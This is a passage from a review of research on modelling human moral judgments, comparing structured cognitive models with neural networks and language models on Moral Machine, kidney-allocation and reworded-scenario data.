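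Sivill's driving data fall somewhere in between. Participants in virtual reality drove at 36 miles per hour towards groups of male figures of different ages and had to choose a lane. Sivill preferred these data to the Moral Machine's because people answering online may be bored or not serious. The model's 82% accuracy shows that the same kind of equation, a weighted sum passed through a logistic curve, also works reasonably well on choices made under time pressure. Sivill estimated new weights, so the result does not show that weights learned from the Moral Machine carry over. Sivill also questions the model's assumption that people's weights follow a bell curve around their group's average, and argues that the results depend on assumptions like this.

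Whether a gap between what people say and what they do counts against a model depends on the model's target. A model of what people judge to be right can be accurate even if people often fail to act on those judgments. But if people imagining a situation misjudge what they would think once they were in it, their answers are an inaccurate record of their judgments too, and the model has the wrong target. The mouse experiment measured choices, so its results can't show whether people make this mistake.

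### Differences between countries

According to Sivill, the Moral Machine had collected over 30 million responses from more than 180 countries by October 2017. In 2018 its creators reported that countries fell into three broad clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. People in the Eastern cluster had a much weaker preference for sparing the young over the old. The participants chose to visit the website, so they are not representative samples of their countries. Still, a single set of weights fitted to everyone would misrepresent a large part of the world.

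The factors that influence people's moral judgments may vary less across cultures than the weight people give each factor. In 2022 Bence Bago and many collaborators repeated earlier trolley experiments with about 27,500 people in 45 countries, which they grouped into Eastern, Southern and Western clusters. In all three clusters, people objected more to a sacrifice when the agent used personal force, such as pushing. In the Western cluster, personal force mattered more when the harm was intended, but whether this held in the Eastern and Southern clusters depended on which participants the researchers excluded. The intention model omits personal force, which seems to matter to people in very different places.

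This is modest support for using one model with different weights in different countries. Bago and co-workers tested whether particular factors have an effect, which is easier than testing whether a complete equation predicts people's answers. Of the models in the table, the CNI model has been tested on the widest range of samples, including ones from China, Iran, Japan, Germany and Australia. Levine and colleagues make a narrower claim for virtual bargaining. They propose that people can imagine such agreements and that their participants' culture accepts this as a way of deciding what is right, though another culture might not.

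### The rarer kinds of test

Researchers usually fit a model to people's average answers to one family of stories and report how well it matches them. They less often fit a model to each person, because this takes many answers per person. Cousins and colleagues did so with Boerstler's kidney data, using 15 people from the first study and 40 from the second. The samples are small, but each person gave hundreds of answers.

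Tests on a wide range of situations are also uncommon. *Morality is Contextual* (2025) presents a model of how context changes moral judgment, based on 300 scenarios and 101 people who answered in English or French. That is far more scenarios than the trolley and fishing studies used, but they cover only six actions, with 50 written variants of each. Success on a new variant of a familiar action would be weaker evidence than success on a new action.

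Some of this research is preregistered, meaning the researchers published their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data, so they couldn't choose whichever analysis gave the best result. Le Pargneux, Chater and Zeitoun preregistered five experiments on agreement-based judgment, with 3,636 participants in total. Levine and colleagues preregistered their comparison of reasonable and protective neighbours, and their results show why one small experiment is not enough. A pilot study suggested that about 90 people would give them a 95% chance of detecting the effect, but their first run had more people than that and still narrowly missed the usual standard for significance (p = 0.055).

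Preregistered contests between complete models are harder to find. The fishing experiments came close, because Levine and colleagues preregistered the two studies in which universalization and its rivals predicted different changes in approval. But they chose threshold problems because universalization makes distinctive predictions there, and they do not claim it is people's main way of judging. They also compared it statistically with the norm-based account, in which people object to an act because others seem to. Adding the location of the threshold improved the predictions, but the evidence was only moderately strong (p = 0.013). A more demanding contest would include cases chosen by supporters of the rival models.

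Those two preregistered studies also excluded many people: 394 of 1,000 recruits in one and 181 of 431 in the other failed the control questions, some of which checked whether they accepted the story's premises. Excluding them makes sense for testing the theory, because someone who thinks the other fishers will secretly use the hook is judging a different situation. But the results then describe people who believed that nobody else would use it, and outside an experiment many people would doubt that.

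## Do they predict better than general-purpose learners?

The Moral Machine survey collected enough answers to compare how well cognitive models and neural networks predict responses to dilemmas that were not used to fit either. Which predicts better depends mainly on the amount of data, because of the trade-off between bias and variance.

### Bias and variance

Bias is error from a model's wrong assumptions, and more data does not remove it. Variance is error from the chance makeup of the sample. A different sample of people would have given slightly different answers, which would have changed the fitted model. A model with more adjustable numbers can fit these chance differences more closely, so it usually has higher variance.

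For an invented example, suppose ten yes-or-no features describe each case, which makes 1,024 possible kinds of case. A structured model assumes that each feature raises or lowers approval by a fixed amount. It has to estimate only 11 numbers: a starting level and one effect per feature. A fully flexible learner assumes nothing and estimates the approval rate for each of the 1,024 kinds separately. With $k$ numbers to estimate and $n$ answers spread evenly over the cases, the average squared error is about

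$$\text{bias}^2 + 0.2 \times \frac{k}{n}$$

where 0.2 is the variance of a single answer when about 72% of people say yes. Suppose the structured model's assumption is slightly wrong, so that its predictions would typically be 5 percentage points off even with unlimited data. The flexible learner has no bias. Their typical errors are:

| Answers | Structured model | Flexible learner |
|---|---|---|
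| 2,000 | 6.0 points | 32 points |
| 10,000 | 5.2 points | 14 points |
| 100,000 | 5.0 points | 4.5 points |
| 1,000,000 | 5.0 points | 1.4 points |

The flexible learner starts to predict better than the structured model at about 81,000 answers. If the structured model had a bias of 10 points instead of 5, this would happen at about 20,000. Real neural networks do better than this learner on small samples, because they apply what they learn from one case to similar ones.

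### Fifteen million decisions

The Moral Machine survey shows people a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car can stay in its lane or swerve, and whoever is in its path dies. The survey uses 20 kinds of character, including a girl, a male executive, a criminal and a dog. Pedestrians may be crossing legally, illegally or where there is no signal.

In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) analysed the 15,226,477 decisions in which an empty car threatened two groups of pedestrians. They began with three choice models, which score each group and use the logistic curve to turn the difference between the scores into a probability. The first gives each character a value and adds up the values in each group. The second uses only two moral principles, penalising groups that the car must swerve to save and groups that are crossing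 illegally. The third, a hybrid, combines the first two and has 22 weights.

Their neural network received the same information but had more than 3,000 parameters. It also had to learn that a girl on the left counts as much as a girl on the right, which the choice models assume.

The researchers fitted every model on about 80% of the dilemmas and tested it on the rest. The test dilemmas were therefore new combinations, though of familiar characters. On small samples the choice models predicted well and the network predicted poorly. The choice models barely improved with more data, while the network kept improving. An earlier version of the study, *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), puts the crossover at about 100,000 decisions, far more than a typical psychology experiment collects. These are the results with the full data:

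| Model | Accuracy on new dilemmas |
|---|---|
| Moral principles only | 63.0% |
| Character values only | 71.9% |
| Hybrid | 75.6% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Estimated upper bound | 80.4% |

The upper bound comes from looking up how people answered each dilemma and predicting the more common answer. It is too high because it uses the same answers it predicts. If only one person judged a dilemma, for example, the lookup is always right. The true ceiling for a model that makes the same prediction for everyone is probably lower than 80.4%, so the network may have been closer to it than it appears in the table.

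A network about thirty times the size doesn't seem to predict much better. In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) trained one with about 104,000 parameters on Moral Machine answers and reached 77.1%. They used a different subset of the data, so this result is not strictly comparable with the smaller network's.

### Repairing the choice model

The network got only 12 more answers right per 1,000 than the hybrid model, but the hybrid's mistakes were unevenly spread. In one dilemma from the earlier version of the study, a pregnant woman is crossing illegally in the car's path and a cat is crossing legally in the other lane. People saved the woman 78% of the time. The network predicted 80%, and the choice model predicted 41%. The choice model had added its penalties for illegal crossing and swerving, which together outweighed the extra value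 it gave the woman over the cat.

Modellers usually find such mistakes by looking for the largest gaps between a model's predictions and the data. In a very large dataset, many of the largest gaps are flukes. The hybrid's largest gap was for a dilemma with four people in the car's path and a dog and three cats in the other lane. According to the data, 99.4% of 649 participants chose to kill the people. In 44 similar dilemmas, 11% to 26% did. Ordinary disagreement among 649 people could hardly produce that result, so a recording fault seems more likely. Changing the model to fit this dilemma would have made it worse.

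Agrawal and colleagues therefore compared the choice model with the network's predictions instead of with the raw data. Let $y$ be the observed answer, $f$ the true tendency behind it, $g$ the choice model's prediction and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y-g)^2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[(f-g)^2\right] + \sigma^2$$

A modeller wants to reduce the first term on the right, but comparing the model with the data reveals only the total. The network estimates $f$ from many similar dilemmas, which filters out much of the noise. With enough data, its own errors become small enough that its predictions are a better guide than the raw answers. Judging a model against these predictions is called scientific regret minimization, because it penalises the model only for missing what was predictable.

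They read through the largest disagreements between the two models, looked for a common pattern and added a term for it. Then they refitted the choice model and repeated the process:

| What they added | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (hybrid model) | 75.6% |
| Six contrasts, such as humans against animals or old against young | 76.0% |
| Further contrasts, such as doctors against other people | 76.4% |
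| Combinations of two factors, such as a contrast and the crossing signal | 76.4% |
| Combinations of three factors, such as a contrast, the signal and the car's path | 76.8% |

The repaired model matched the network's accuracy. The network remained slightly ahead (0.833 against 0.830) on a second measure, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen "yes" than to a randomly chosen "no".

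An automatic search without the network's guidance did worse. It started with 1,562 features, including every combination of two or three of the hybrid's inputs, and removed those with no reliable effect. The remaining 181 features gave an accuracy of 75.8%. A contrast such as humans versus animals depends on all the characters at once, so combinations of three inputs could not express it.

The final model is less simple than its form suggests, because many of its roughly 200 weights make sense only in combination. For example, it gives a man a value of 0.339 and a dog a value of 0.333, but it also has a separate weight of 1.034 for dilemmas that set humans against animals. The character values alone could mislead a reader into thinking that people care about men and dogs almost equally.

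The choice model caught up only after the researchers used the network to improve it, and training that network required millions of answers. Adding the six contrasts they found to the network's inputs improved its predictions on small samples but made almost no difference on large ones, where it had apparently learned them already.

### Do people protect criminals less?

A pattern found by searching one dataset may not exist elsewhere, so Agrawal and colleagues ran preregistered experiments to test three of the patterns they had found. They recruited 2,086 new participants, who each judged 28 dilemmas.

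In the first pattern, the model overestimated how often people would save a criminal instead of an animal. Its term for choosing between humans and animals caused this error, though it improved most predictions. Participants in the experiment chose whether to save a dog or one of four people: a criminal, a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary man. The researchers also varied the crossing signal and which of the two was in the car's path. Participants saved the criminal in 63–78% of cases and the other people in 79–91%. They saved the criminal significantly less often in all 18 comparisons, by 9 to 24 percentage points.

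Goel and colleagues' network learned a similar pattern from the original survey. Including a criminal in a group lowered the network's predicted preference for that group by 10 percentage points, the largest drop for any character.

However, the new participants were much more willing to save criminals than the original ones. When a criminal was crossing illegally in the car's path, 37% of people in the Moral Machine saved the criminal instead of the dog, compared with 63% in the experiment. People in the experiment still protected criminals less than others, as in the original survey, but a model fitted to that survey would predict the wrong majority in this case.

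The second experiment tested whether people excuse children for crossing illegally. In a simple additive model, choosing between a girl and an old woman is the same as choosing between a girl with a woman and an old woman with a woman, because the woman added to each side cancels out. But when the girl was crossing illegally in the car's path, 66% of people in the original survey saved her if she was alone and only 53% did if she was with the woman. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people blame the adult. In the experiment, three of the four differences they predicted were statistically significant. But the supplementary results list those differences in the opposite direction from the original data, possibly because someone swapped the labels.

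The third experiment used crossings with no signal. Participants treated a man or a heavier person in the car's path almost as if that person were crossing illegally, but gave a woman or an athlete more benefit of the doubt. The results matched all eight of the researchers' predictions.

### Learning one person's values from eight answers

These models make one prediction for everybody. Predicting each person separately is harder because a typical Moral Machine session contains only 13 dilemmas. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) uses hierarchical inference, as Kleiman-Weiner's simulated learner did, to predict each person's judgments from the group's answers as well as their own.

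Suppose the average weight on sparing children in a group is 1, and individuals' weights vary around it with a variance of 0.25. One person's eight answers suggest a weight of 3, but eight answers are weak evidence, so this estimate has a variance of 1. The model averages the two figures and gives each one more influence the smaller its variance:

$$\frac{1/0.25 + 3/1}{1/0.25 + 1/1} = 1.4$$

If the person had given 80 answers that implied the same weight, the variance of the estimate from their answers would be about 0.1 and the result would be 2.4. So the more answers a person gives, the more the model relies on those answers rather than on the group. The model also learns which weights are correlated. If people who value infants highly tend to value pregnant women highly too, one answer about infants helps the model estimate both weights.

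Kim and colleagues drew respondents from a pool of 10,000, fitted their hierarchical model to each person's first eight answers and predicted the other five. They compared it with three simpler models: two that gave everybody the same weights, and one that estimated each person's weights from that person's answers alone. As the number of respondents rose from 4 to 128, the hierarchical model kept improving. The model that treated people separately did not, because it didn't use other people's answers.

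This is evidence for borrowing information from a group, but none of the three competing models was a neural network. Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger (2020), in *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*, compared neural networks with the hierarchical model using simulated Moral Machine participants. The networks predicted the group's decisions better than the hierarchical model when the simulated participants violated that model's assumptions. This is again the effect of bias, although a simulation cannot show how much real people depart from those assumptions.

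### A separate model for each kidney participant

With several hundred answers per person, researchers can fit each person's model using only that person's answers. Cousins and colleagues did this with the kidney data that Boerstler's team collected. Their two-stage model edits each feature, then compares the two patients' totals. In the basic version, features cannot affect each other, but another version lets chosen features change how the others count. For instance, one participant seemed to consider how long a patient would live only if the patient had no dependents. In the kidney tests, the model could use one such feature per person. The researchers also required each feature to count in a consistent direction, so that more dependents could not help a patient at one point and hurt them at another.

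After removing the questions that participants saw repeatedly, the researchers had an average of about 383 answers per person in the first study and 330 in the second. They fitted the models on 70% of each person's answers and tested them on the rest, repeating this 20 times. They also created five simulated people who followed rules that real participants had described in interviews. These are the average accuracies of the two-stage model and four of its ten rivals:

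| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Small neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

On real people, the two-stage model is at best one point ahead of logistic regression, and accuracies typically varied by five or six points around these averages. But logistic regression is also a structured model, of the same kind as the three-penalty model of the kidney choice. Both structured models beat the general-purpose ones in the second study, as expected from the bias-variance argument for samples of about 230 training answers. The neural network may also have done worse partly because it apparently had to learn from the data that the order of the patients makes no difference, while the structured models had this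 built in.

Inconsistency in real participants' answers may also have left little room for better predictions. The questions that measured how consistently people answered were removed, so the noise ceiling for the remaining questions is unknown.

The gain is clearer on the simulated people, some of whom used thresholds. One of them gave a point to any patient who had waited more than six years. A seven-year wait therefore counted for more than a six-year wait, but a five-year wait counted for no more than a one-year wait. Logistic regression gives every extra year the same weight, so it wrongly treats the second difference as four times as important as the first. The two-stage model can learn a step at six years. In tests with 10 to 100 training answers, it also reached high accuracy with fewer answers than the other models, and its advantage was again clearest on the simulated people.

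This was a favourable test, because the researchers simulated the kinds of rule that their model was designed to learn. The one simulated person on whom it did not beat both logistic regression and the neural network is informative. This person counted how many features favoured each patient and chose the one with the higher count. Consider three invented patients with no criminal record:

| Patient | Dependents | Years of life gained | Years waiting |
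|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 15 | 2 |

A beats B on two features, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. No set of total scores can reproduce this cycle, so the two-stage model's assumptions rule it out. Cousins and colleagues present these assumptions partly as ideals and acknowledge that people sometimes violate them. An assumption reduces variance by excluding patterns, but it creates bias if people follow one of the excluded patterns.

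### Combining the two approaches

The main test of using a cognitive model to produce training data for a neural network involved gambles, not moral judgments. In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) ran BEAST, a psychological model of how people choose between risky options, on tens of thousands of invented gambles. They trained a neural network to reproduce BEAST's predictions, then slowly fine-tuned it on real people's choices.

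In a 2015 prediction contest with only 90 problems, a neural network trained directly on the gambles missed the share of people choosing an option by a typical 27 percentage points. BEAST missed by 10, and the pretrained network by about 7. The researchers then collected 242,879 choices on 13,006 problems to see how long this advantage would last:

| Share of training problems used | Ordinary network | Pretrained network |
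|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 points | 13 points |
| 4% | 14 points or more | 12 points |
| 100% | 9.7 points | 9.7 points |

The pretrained network was more accurate with 4% of the problems than a random forest trained on all of them. With all the data, the psychological theory made almost no difference. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021), a review of research on human decisions, similarly concludes that with enough data machine learning predicts better, but that psychological theory is still likely to help.

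Moral judgment could benefit more from this method, since large collections of moral judgments are rare outside the Moral Machine. But the method needs a model that can automatically generate judgments for thousands of invented cases. The Moral Machine's choice model can do this because each dilemma is a list of characters and signals, whereas the intention model needs someone to draw a causal diagram for each ordinary story first. Bourgin and colleagues also leave open how good a theory must be to help.

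Two studies from 2026 suggest other ways to combine the approaches, though neither tested moral judgments. In one, *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained 14 language models on 10.7 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. Models with 0.6 to 1 billion parameters could predict new participants' choices as well as one with 70 billion. Oh and Gobet propose using the small models to estimate the noise ceiling, much as Agrawal and colleagues used their network to find what a choice model was missing. Oh and Gobet consider these estimates trustworthy only for the kinds of experiment in the training data.

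In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) automated the search for explicit rules. They studied wrong answers to visual puzzles in which people work out how one coloured grid turns into another. They gave a language model a correct program for a puzzle and a person's wrong answer, and the model proposed small edits to the program that might produce that answer. They kept only the edited programs that produced the answer when run. This method reproduced 49.1% of the wrong answers, excluding trivial ones.

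That percentage can't be compared with the moral models' accuracies, because the language model was given each answer before it searched for a matching program. Many answers also matched more than one program. To use the method on moral judgments, researchers would need a starting program to edit, and moral dilemmas have no agreed correct solution to serve as one.

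## Which approach holds up on unfamiliar cases?

Researchers tested the Moral Machine and kidney models on cases they had set aside at random. Such cases resemble the ones used for fitting. An AI system would also meet cases that don't, and it could fail on them in several ways. The kidney survey can illustrate four kinds of distribution shift:

| Shift | Example | Cognitive model | General-purpose learner |
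|---|---|---|---|
| New combination | An old, heavy-drinking patient, when the survey paired old age only with light drinking | Predicts well if the features combine as the model assumes | Predicts well if the training data contain similar combinations |
| New feature | A patient who once donated a kidney to a sister | Gives the same answer as before until someone adds an input and a weight | Gives an answer, which may or may not reflect the donation |
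| New wording | "Seldom touches alcohol" instead of "one drink a month" | Gives the same answer if someone codes the description correctly | Gives the same answer only if training has made the two phrases equivalent |
| New population | People in another country judge the patients | Needs new weights, and possibly a new structure | Needs new answers, possibly a great many |

A cognitive model extrapolates well only if its structure still holds and its inputs are correct. A general-purpose learner assumes no fixed psychological structure, but it depends on new cases resembling its training data. Large language models have an advantage here over the small neural networks in the Moral Machine and kidney studies because they have processed a huge amount of text, so they can respond to a donated kidney or an unusual phrase that no survey included.

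### New combinations of familiar acts

In the Moral Machine data, both approaches handled new combinations of familiar characters fairly well, and the repaired choice model was as accurate as the neural network. But because the researchers chose the test dilemmas at random, the training data probably included dilemmas very similar to most of them. A harder test would be to withhold a whole type of combination from training, such as every dilemma that sets a pregnant woman against an animal.

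Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, studied combinations in more detail, though mainly in language models' judgments rather than people's. They asked whether a model's judgment of a person follows from its judgments of the person's separate acts. Ten language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, first compared pairs of people, each described by one act, and chose the morally better person. These choices gave each of 229 acts an Elo rating, which is a Bradley-Terry score scaled so that a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of being chosen. The models then compared people described by two acts each, which gave ratings for 160 two-act profiles.

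Adding the ratings of the two acts explained 73% of the variation in the profiles' ratings. A simple additive rule would therefore carry over to most new combinations of these acts. Its errors were systematic, however. Compare someone who has done something heroic and something slightly wrong with someone who has done two small good deeds. The two kinds of profile had almost the same average total (2,119 and 2,120 points), but the models rated the heroic profiles 35 points higher on average. By the Elo formula, this turns an even contest into a 55% chance of winning:

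$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{-35/400}} \approx 0.55$$

The effect is small, but it appeared in all ten models. It remained when the researchers replaced the additive rule with a flexible curve, so a better-fitting function of the total would not remove it.

Twenty-five people judged ten of the same pairs. When one profile had a much higher total, they agreed with the models' ranking 91% of the time. Five pairs compared a profile containing heroism and a minor wrong with one containing two small good deeds. On those, people agreed with the models only 62% of the time (95% interval 49% to 76%), although all ten models favoured the same profile in each pair. So the models' agreement with one another would be a poor guide to how much people agree.

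A cognitive model would need its own rule for combining acts, and psychologists have not settled on one. Zhang and colleagues cite a 1974 experiment in which a person's worst deed dominated the overall judgment and good deeds only partly offset it. That rule would favour the person with two small good deeds, but the 25 participants slightly favoured the other person. A model with the wrong rule could predict judgments of single acts perfectly and still mispredict judgments of people who have done several things.

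### New facts about the situation

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, changed the circumstances of moral dilemmas while keeping the available actions the same. In one dilemma, a gang is holding hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. One type of variant spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and a third replaced strangers with people close to the decision-maker, such as family. The researchers tested 22 language models on 302 dilemmas and their variants, and 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas.

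Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. People also became more willing, by 12 points when the victims were close to them, by 10.5 when the suffering was vivid and by 8 when the story spelled out the benefit. Unlike people, most of the language models responded most strongly to the benefit.

Agreement on the original dilemmas did not predict whether a model would respond to changes as people did. GPT-4o-mini matched people's leaning (for, against or undecided) on 65% of the original dilemmas. A much smaller model, OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, matched it on only 35%. Yet the smaller model's shifts tracked people's more closely for two of the three changes:

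| Change to the story | GPT-4o-mini | OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit spelled out | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Vivid suffering | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Close relationship | 0.28 | 0.18 |

These are rank correlations across at most 20 dilemmas, so the differences between the two columns mean little. The human figures are also noisy, because each participant saw only one of the four versions of a dilemma, which leaves about 33 people per version. When opinion is evenly split, the standard error of a shift between two such groups is about 12 points, as large as the average effect of a close relationship. Even a model that perfectly predicted people's true shifts would therefore have shown only a modest correlation. The study is better evidence that language models and people differ on average than of which language model is most human-like.

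The cognitive models make clear predictions about these changes, although Sauter and Schirmer did not test any. Kleiman-Weiner's model of social relationships gives kin extra weight, so it predicts that people will break a rule more readily for their family. None of the main models has an input for how vividly a story describes suffering, so they predict no shift when only the vividness changes, whereas people's answers shifted by about 10 points. Someone who wants to predict survey answers would count this as a mistake, but someone choosing a learning target might prefer a model that responds only to the facts.

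A change in circumstances can also alter the method people use to judge, which is harder to fix than a missing input. In *Resource-rational moral judgment* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2024), people considered two dilemmas in which the researchers varied the stakes. The higher the stakes, the more people relied on an effortful way of judging instead of a general rule. A model fitted only to low-stakes cases might contain only the rule and would apply it to cases where people have stopped using it. Resource-rational contractualism predicts the switch, but a developer would still have to estimate when it happens. The same study found mixed evidence that language models switch in this way.

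In their work on queue-jumping, Awad and colleagues write that hand-written rules fail when they are too general for an unusual case, and that learning from examples fails when a justified exception looks very different from the training data. They propose modeling how people decide that a rule doesn't apply. This could cover exceptions nobody has listed, provided people use the same reasoning for them.

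### From Delphi to Centaur

The ETHICS benchmark, a 2021 collection of labelled moral scenarios, has an ordinary test set and a harder one filtered to contain examples that models tended to get wrong. Language models of the time scored much lower on the harder set. Some of that drop was inevitable because the filter selected for mistakes, so we can't tell from the lower scores which kind of shift the models handled badly.

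Liwei Jiang and co-workers trained Delphi, a more specialised model, on crowdsourced moral judgments. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) reviews this research and reports that Delphi substantially outperformed general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and adjusted to subtle changes of context. It also reproduced biases in its training data. Delphi's developers recommended combining language models with systems that represent moral theories explicitly.

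Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) had a much broader aim in *Centaur*. They presented their model as able to predict behaviour in any experiment that researchers can describe in ordinary language. They built it by fine-tuning the language model Llama 3.1 70B on the collection of 160 psychology experiments that Oh and Gobet later used for their smaller models, and their tests outside the training data included moral decisions. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) lists six categories of training data: decision-making, memory, supervised learning, two kinds of task about choosing actions for reward, and a miscellaneous group. None is specifically moral, so a good prediction of moral judgments would have to come from what Llama had already learned from text or from general patterns in how people make choices.

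### Changing one word

Schröder and colleagues gave Centaur a more demanding test. In 2023 Danica Dillion and co-workers had found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios and people's ratings. Schröder's team suspected that the scenarios were too similar to text on which the model had been trained. They picked 30 and rewrote each so that the wording stayed almost the same but the meaning changed, sometimes by altering a single letter. After excluding people who failed an attention check, they had 374 American participants, each of whom rated either the original scenarios or the rewritten ones from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). These are five of the pairs, with the average rating before and after the change:

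| Original | Rewording | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | … to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | … rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Paying off debts before buying things for oneself | … before buying food for one's children | 2.56 → −0.32 | 3.70 → 3.81 |
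| Setting traps to kill stray cats | … to kill rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Rescuing an injured kitten from a tree | Rescuing a tree from an injured kitten | 3.05 → 0.80 | 3.78 → 3.61 |

People's ratings moved by an average of 2.20 points. The language models' ratings moved much less, and their correlation with people's ratings fell sharply:

| Model | Correlation on originals | Correlation on rewordings | Average change in rating |
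|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

People's ratings of the original scenarios correlated at 0.54 with people's ratings of the rewritten ones, so a model that ignored every rewording and repeated the old human ratings would have got the same score. GPT-4o-mini did no better than that, and Llama and Centaur did only slightly better. Training on millions of choices from psychology experiments gave Centaur no advantage over the Llama model it came from.

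Schröder and colleagues argue that this result occurs because training on text leads a language model to respond similarly to similar strings of words, even when their meanings are opposed. A cognitive model would not fail in this way if a person coded its inputs, because the person would assign "wrongfully" and "rightfully" different values for whether the prisoners deserved punishment. This advantage comes from the person's coding rather than from the model's equation.

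### Were the rewordings fair?

Some of the rewritten scenarios are bizarre, such as the one with the tree in need of rescue and another that involves closing an elevator door on an elderly mosquito. The researchers warned both participants and models that strange words were not errors, but people may still have been unsure what they were judging.

Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this objection in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*. People rated Schröder's reworded scenarios as more confusing than the originals, with an average rating of 2.70 compared with 1.45, and disagreed more about the reworded ones. Dillion's team then wrote 72 clearer revisions of earlier scenarios, which changed the help or harm involved, the victim's vulnerability or the agent's intention. They collected ratings from 727 Americans and compared them with ratings from GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 and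 Qwen-3-32B. The models' correlations with people were 0.97 to 0.98 on the original scenarios and still 0.89 to 0.95 on the new ones.

This is good evidence that language models can follow many changes of meaning. It also shows that the age of Schröder's models cannot fully explain their poor results. The four models tested on the new scenarios included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, which had both done badly on Schröder's rewordings, yet the weakest correlation was 0.89. The choice of scenarios evidently matters a great deal.

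Confusion doesn't fully explain the earlier failures either. On Schröder's scenarios, the models' average error was 1.08 points larger for the rewordings than for the originals. After Dillion and colleagues adjusted for confusion, the gap was still 0.63 points. When they also adjusted for how much people disagreed, it fell to 0.44 and was no longer statistically significant. But the 95% interval ran from −0.21 to 1.08, so the data are consistent with either no remaining gap or one as large as the original. Dillion and colleagues acknowledge that people may disagree more about scenarios that are truly difficult, in which case adjusting for disagreement would hide some of the models' real errors.

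Several of Schröder's examples are clear. Most readers will easily understand a campaign to release rightfully convicted prisoners, but GPT-4o-mini rated it almost exactly like a campaign to release innocent ones. Schröder's team also kept the text almost identical while changing its meaning, so that a model relying on similar wording would fail, whereas Dillion's team set out to vary morally important factors in clear stories, where the text may change more along with the meaning. It is reasonable to conclude that language models generalise well to new, ordinary scenarios and that the older models could miss a decisive word.

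Here too, a model's ratings can correlate highly with human ratings and still have sizeable errors. GPT-5 had the highest overall correlation in Dillion's study, 0.97, but its typical error (the square root of its mean squared error) was 1 point on the scale from −4 to +4, compared with about 0.75 for Qwen-3-32B. When the researchers randomly split the human participants into two groups, the groups' average ratings of a scenario differed by only 0.23 points.

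### Wording that should make no difference

The opposite mistake is to change a verdict when only the presentation has changed. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen, 2026) tested for this using personal conflicts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole". Small surface edits reversed 7.5% of the models' verdicts, which is hardly more than chance variation, since the models gave a different verdict 4–13% of the time when they received the same text again. Retelling the conflict from another point of view while preserving its content reversed 24.3%. People may also judge a story differently depending on who tells it, so human judgment may share this instability. It would still be a serious problem for a learning target, because users could get a more favourable verdict by telling the story more skilfully.

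The form of the question can have similar effects. Earlier studies reported that language models' answers to moral dilemmas depended on whether the question invited a "yes" or a "no". *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (Huang, 2026) attributes this bias to the order and wording of the answers rather than to a change in moral judgment. A label collected from a single question format can therefore misrepresent how a model would answer in other formats. Cognitive models avoid this problem once their inputs are fixed, but the way a story is presented may influence whoever reads it and supplies those inputs.

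A system that could tell when a case was outside its competence could ask a person for help. Dillion and colleagues found that GPT-5 predicted quite well which scenarios people would find confusing (a correlation of 0.81) and, less well, where they would disagree (about 0.5). But its stated confidence was almost unrelated to its error in predicting the average rating. For GPT-4o-mini, higher confidence went with slightly larger errors. A developer could use such estimates to flag ambiguous cases, but not to decide when to trust the model.

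### Other people's judgments

Dillion and colleagues also tested language models on family values in 32 countries. The data came from an international survey that samples at least 1,000 adults per country and was published after both models were trained. GPT-4.1's predictions of each country's average answers to 36 questions correlated with the real averages at 0.60, and Llama 3.3 70B's at 0.50. Both correlations are far lower than those for the American moral scenarios, but the questions also differed, so the drop can't be attributed to the change of population alone. Within this survey, though, GPT-4.1's mean squared error was two to three times as large for Japan, Greece, France, Taiwan and Denmark as for the countries it predicted best, which included the United States.

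Describing a person to the model helped only a little. The researchers gave Llama details of 500 real people per country, including age, sex, education, employment and religion, and asked it to answer as each person would. Its answers correlated with the real people's at 0.28. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) reports a similar result for five language models that rated a story about a doctor who discovers fraudulent billing. Adding the demographic profiles and narratives of two human samples to the prompts barely changed the models' ratings. This study's design cannot separate the effect of adopting a perspective from other differences, so it does not show that such prompts are always useless.

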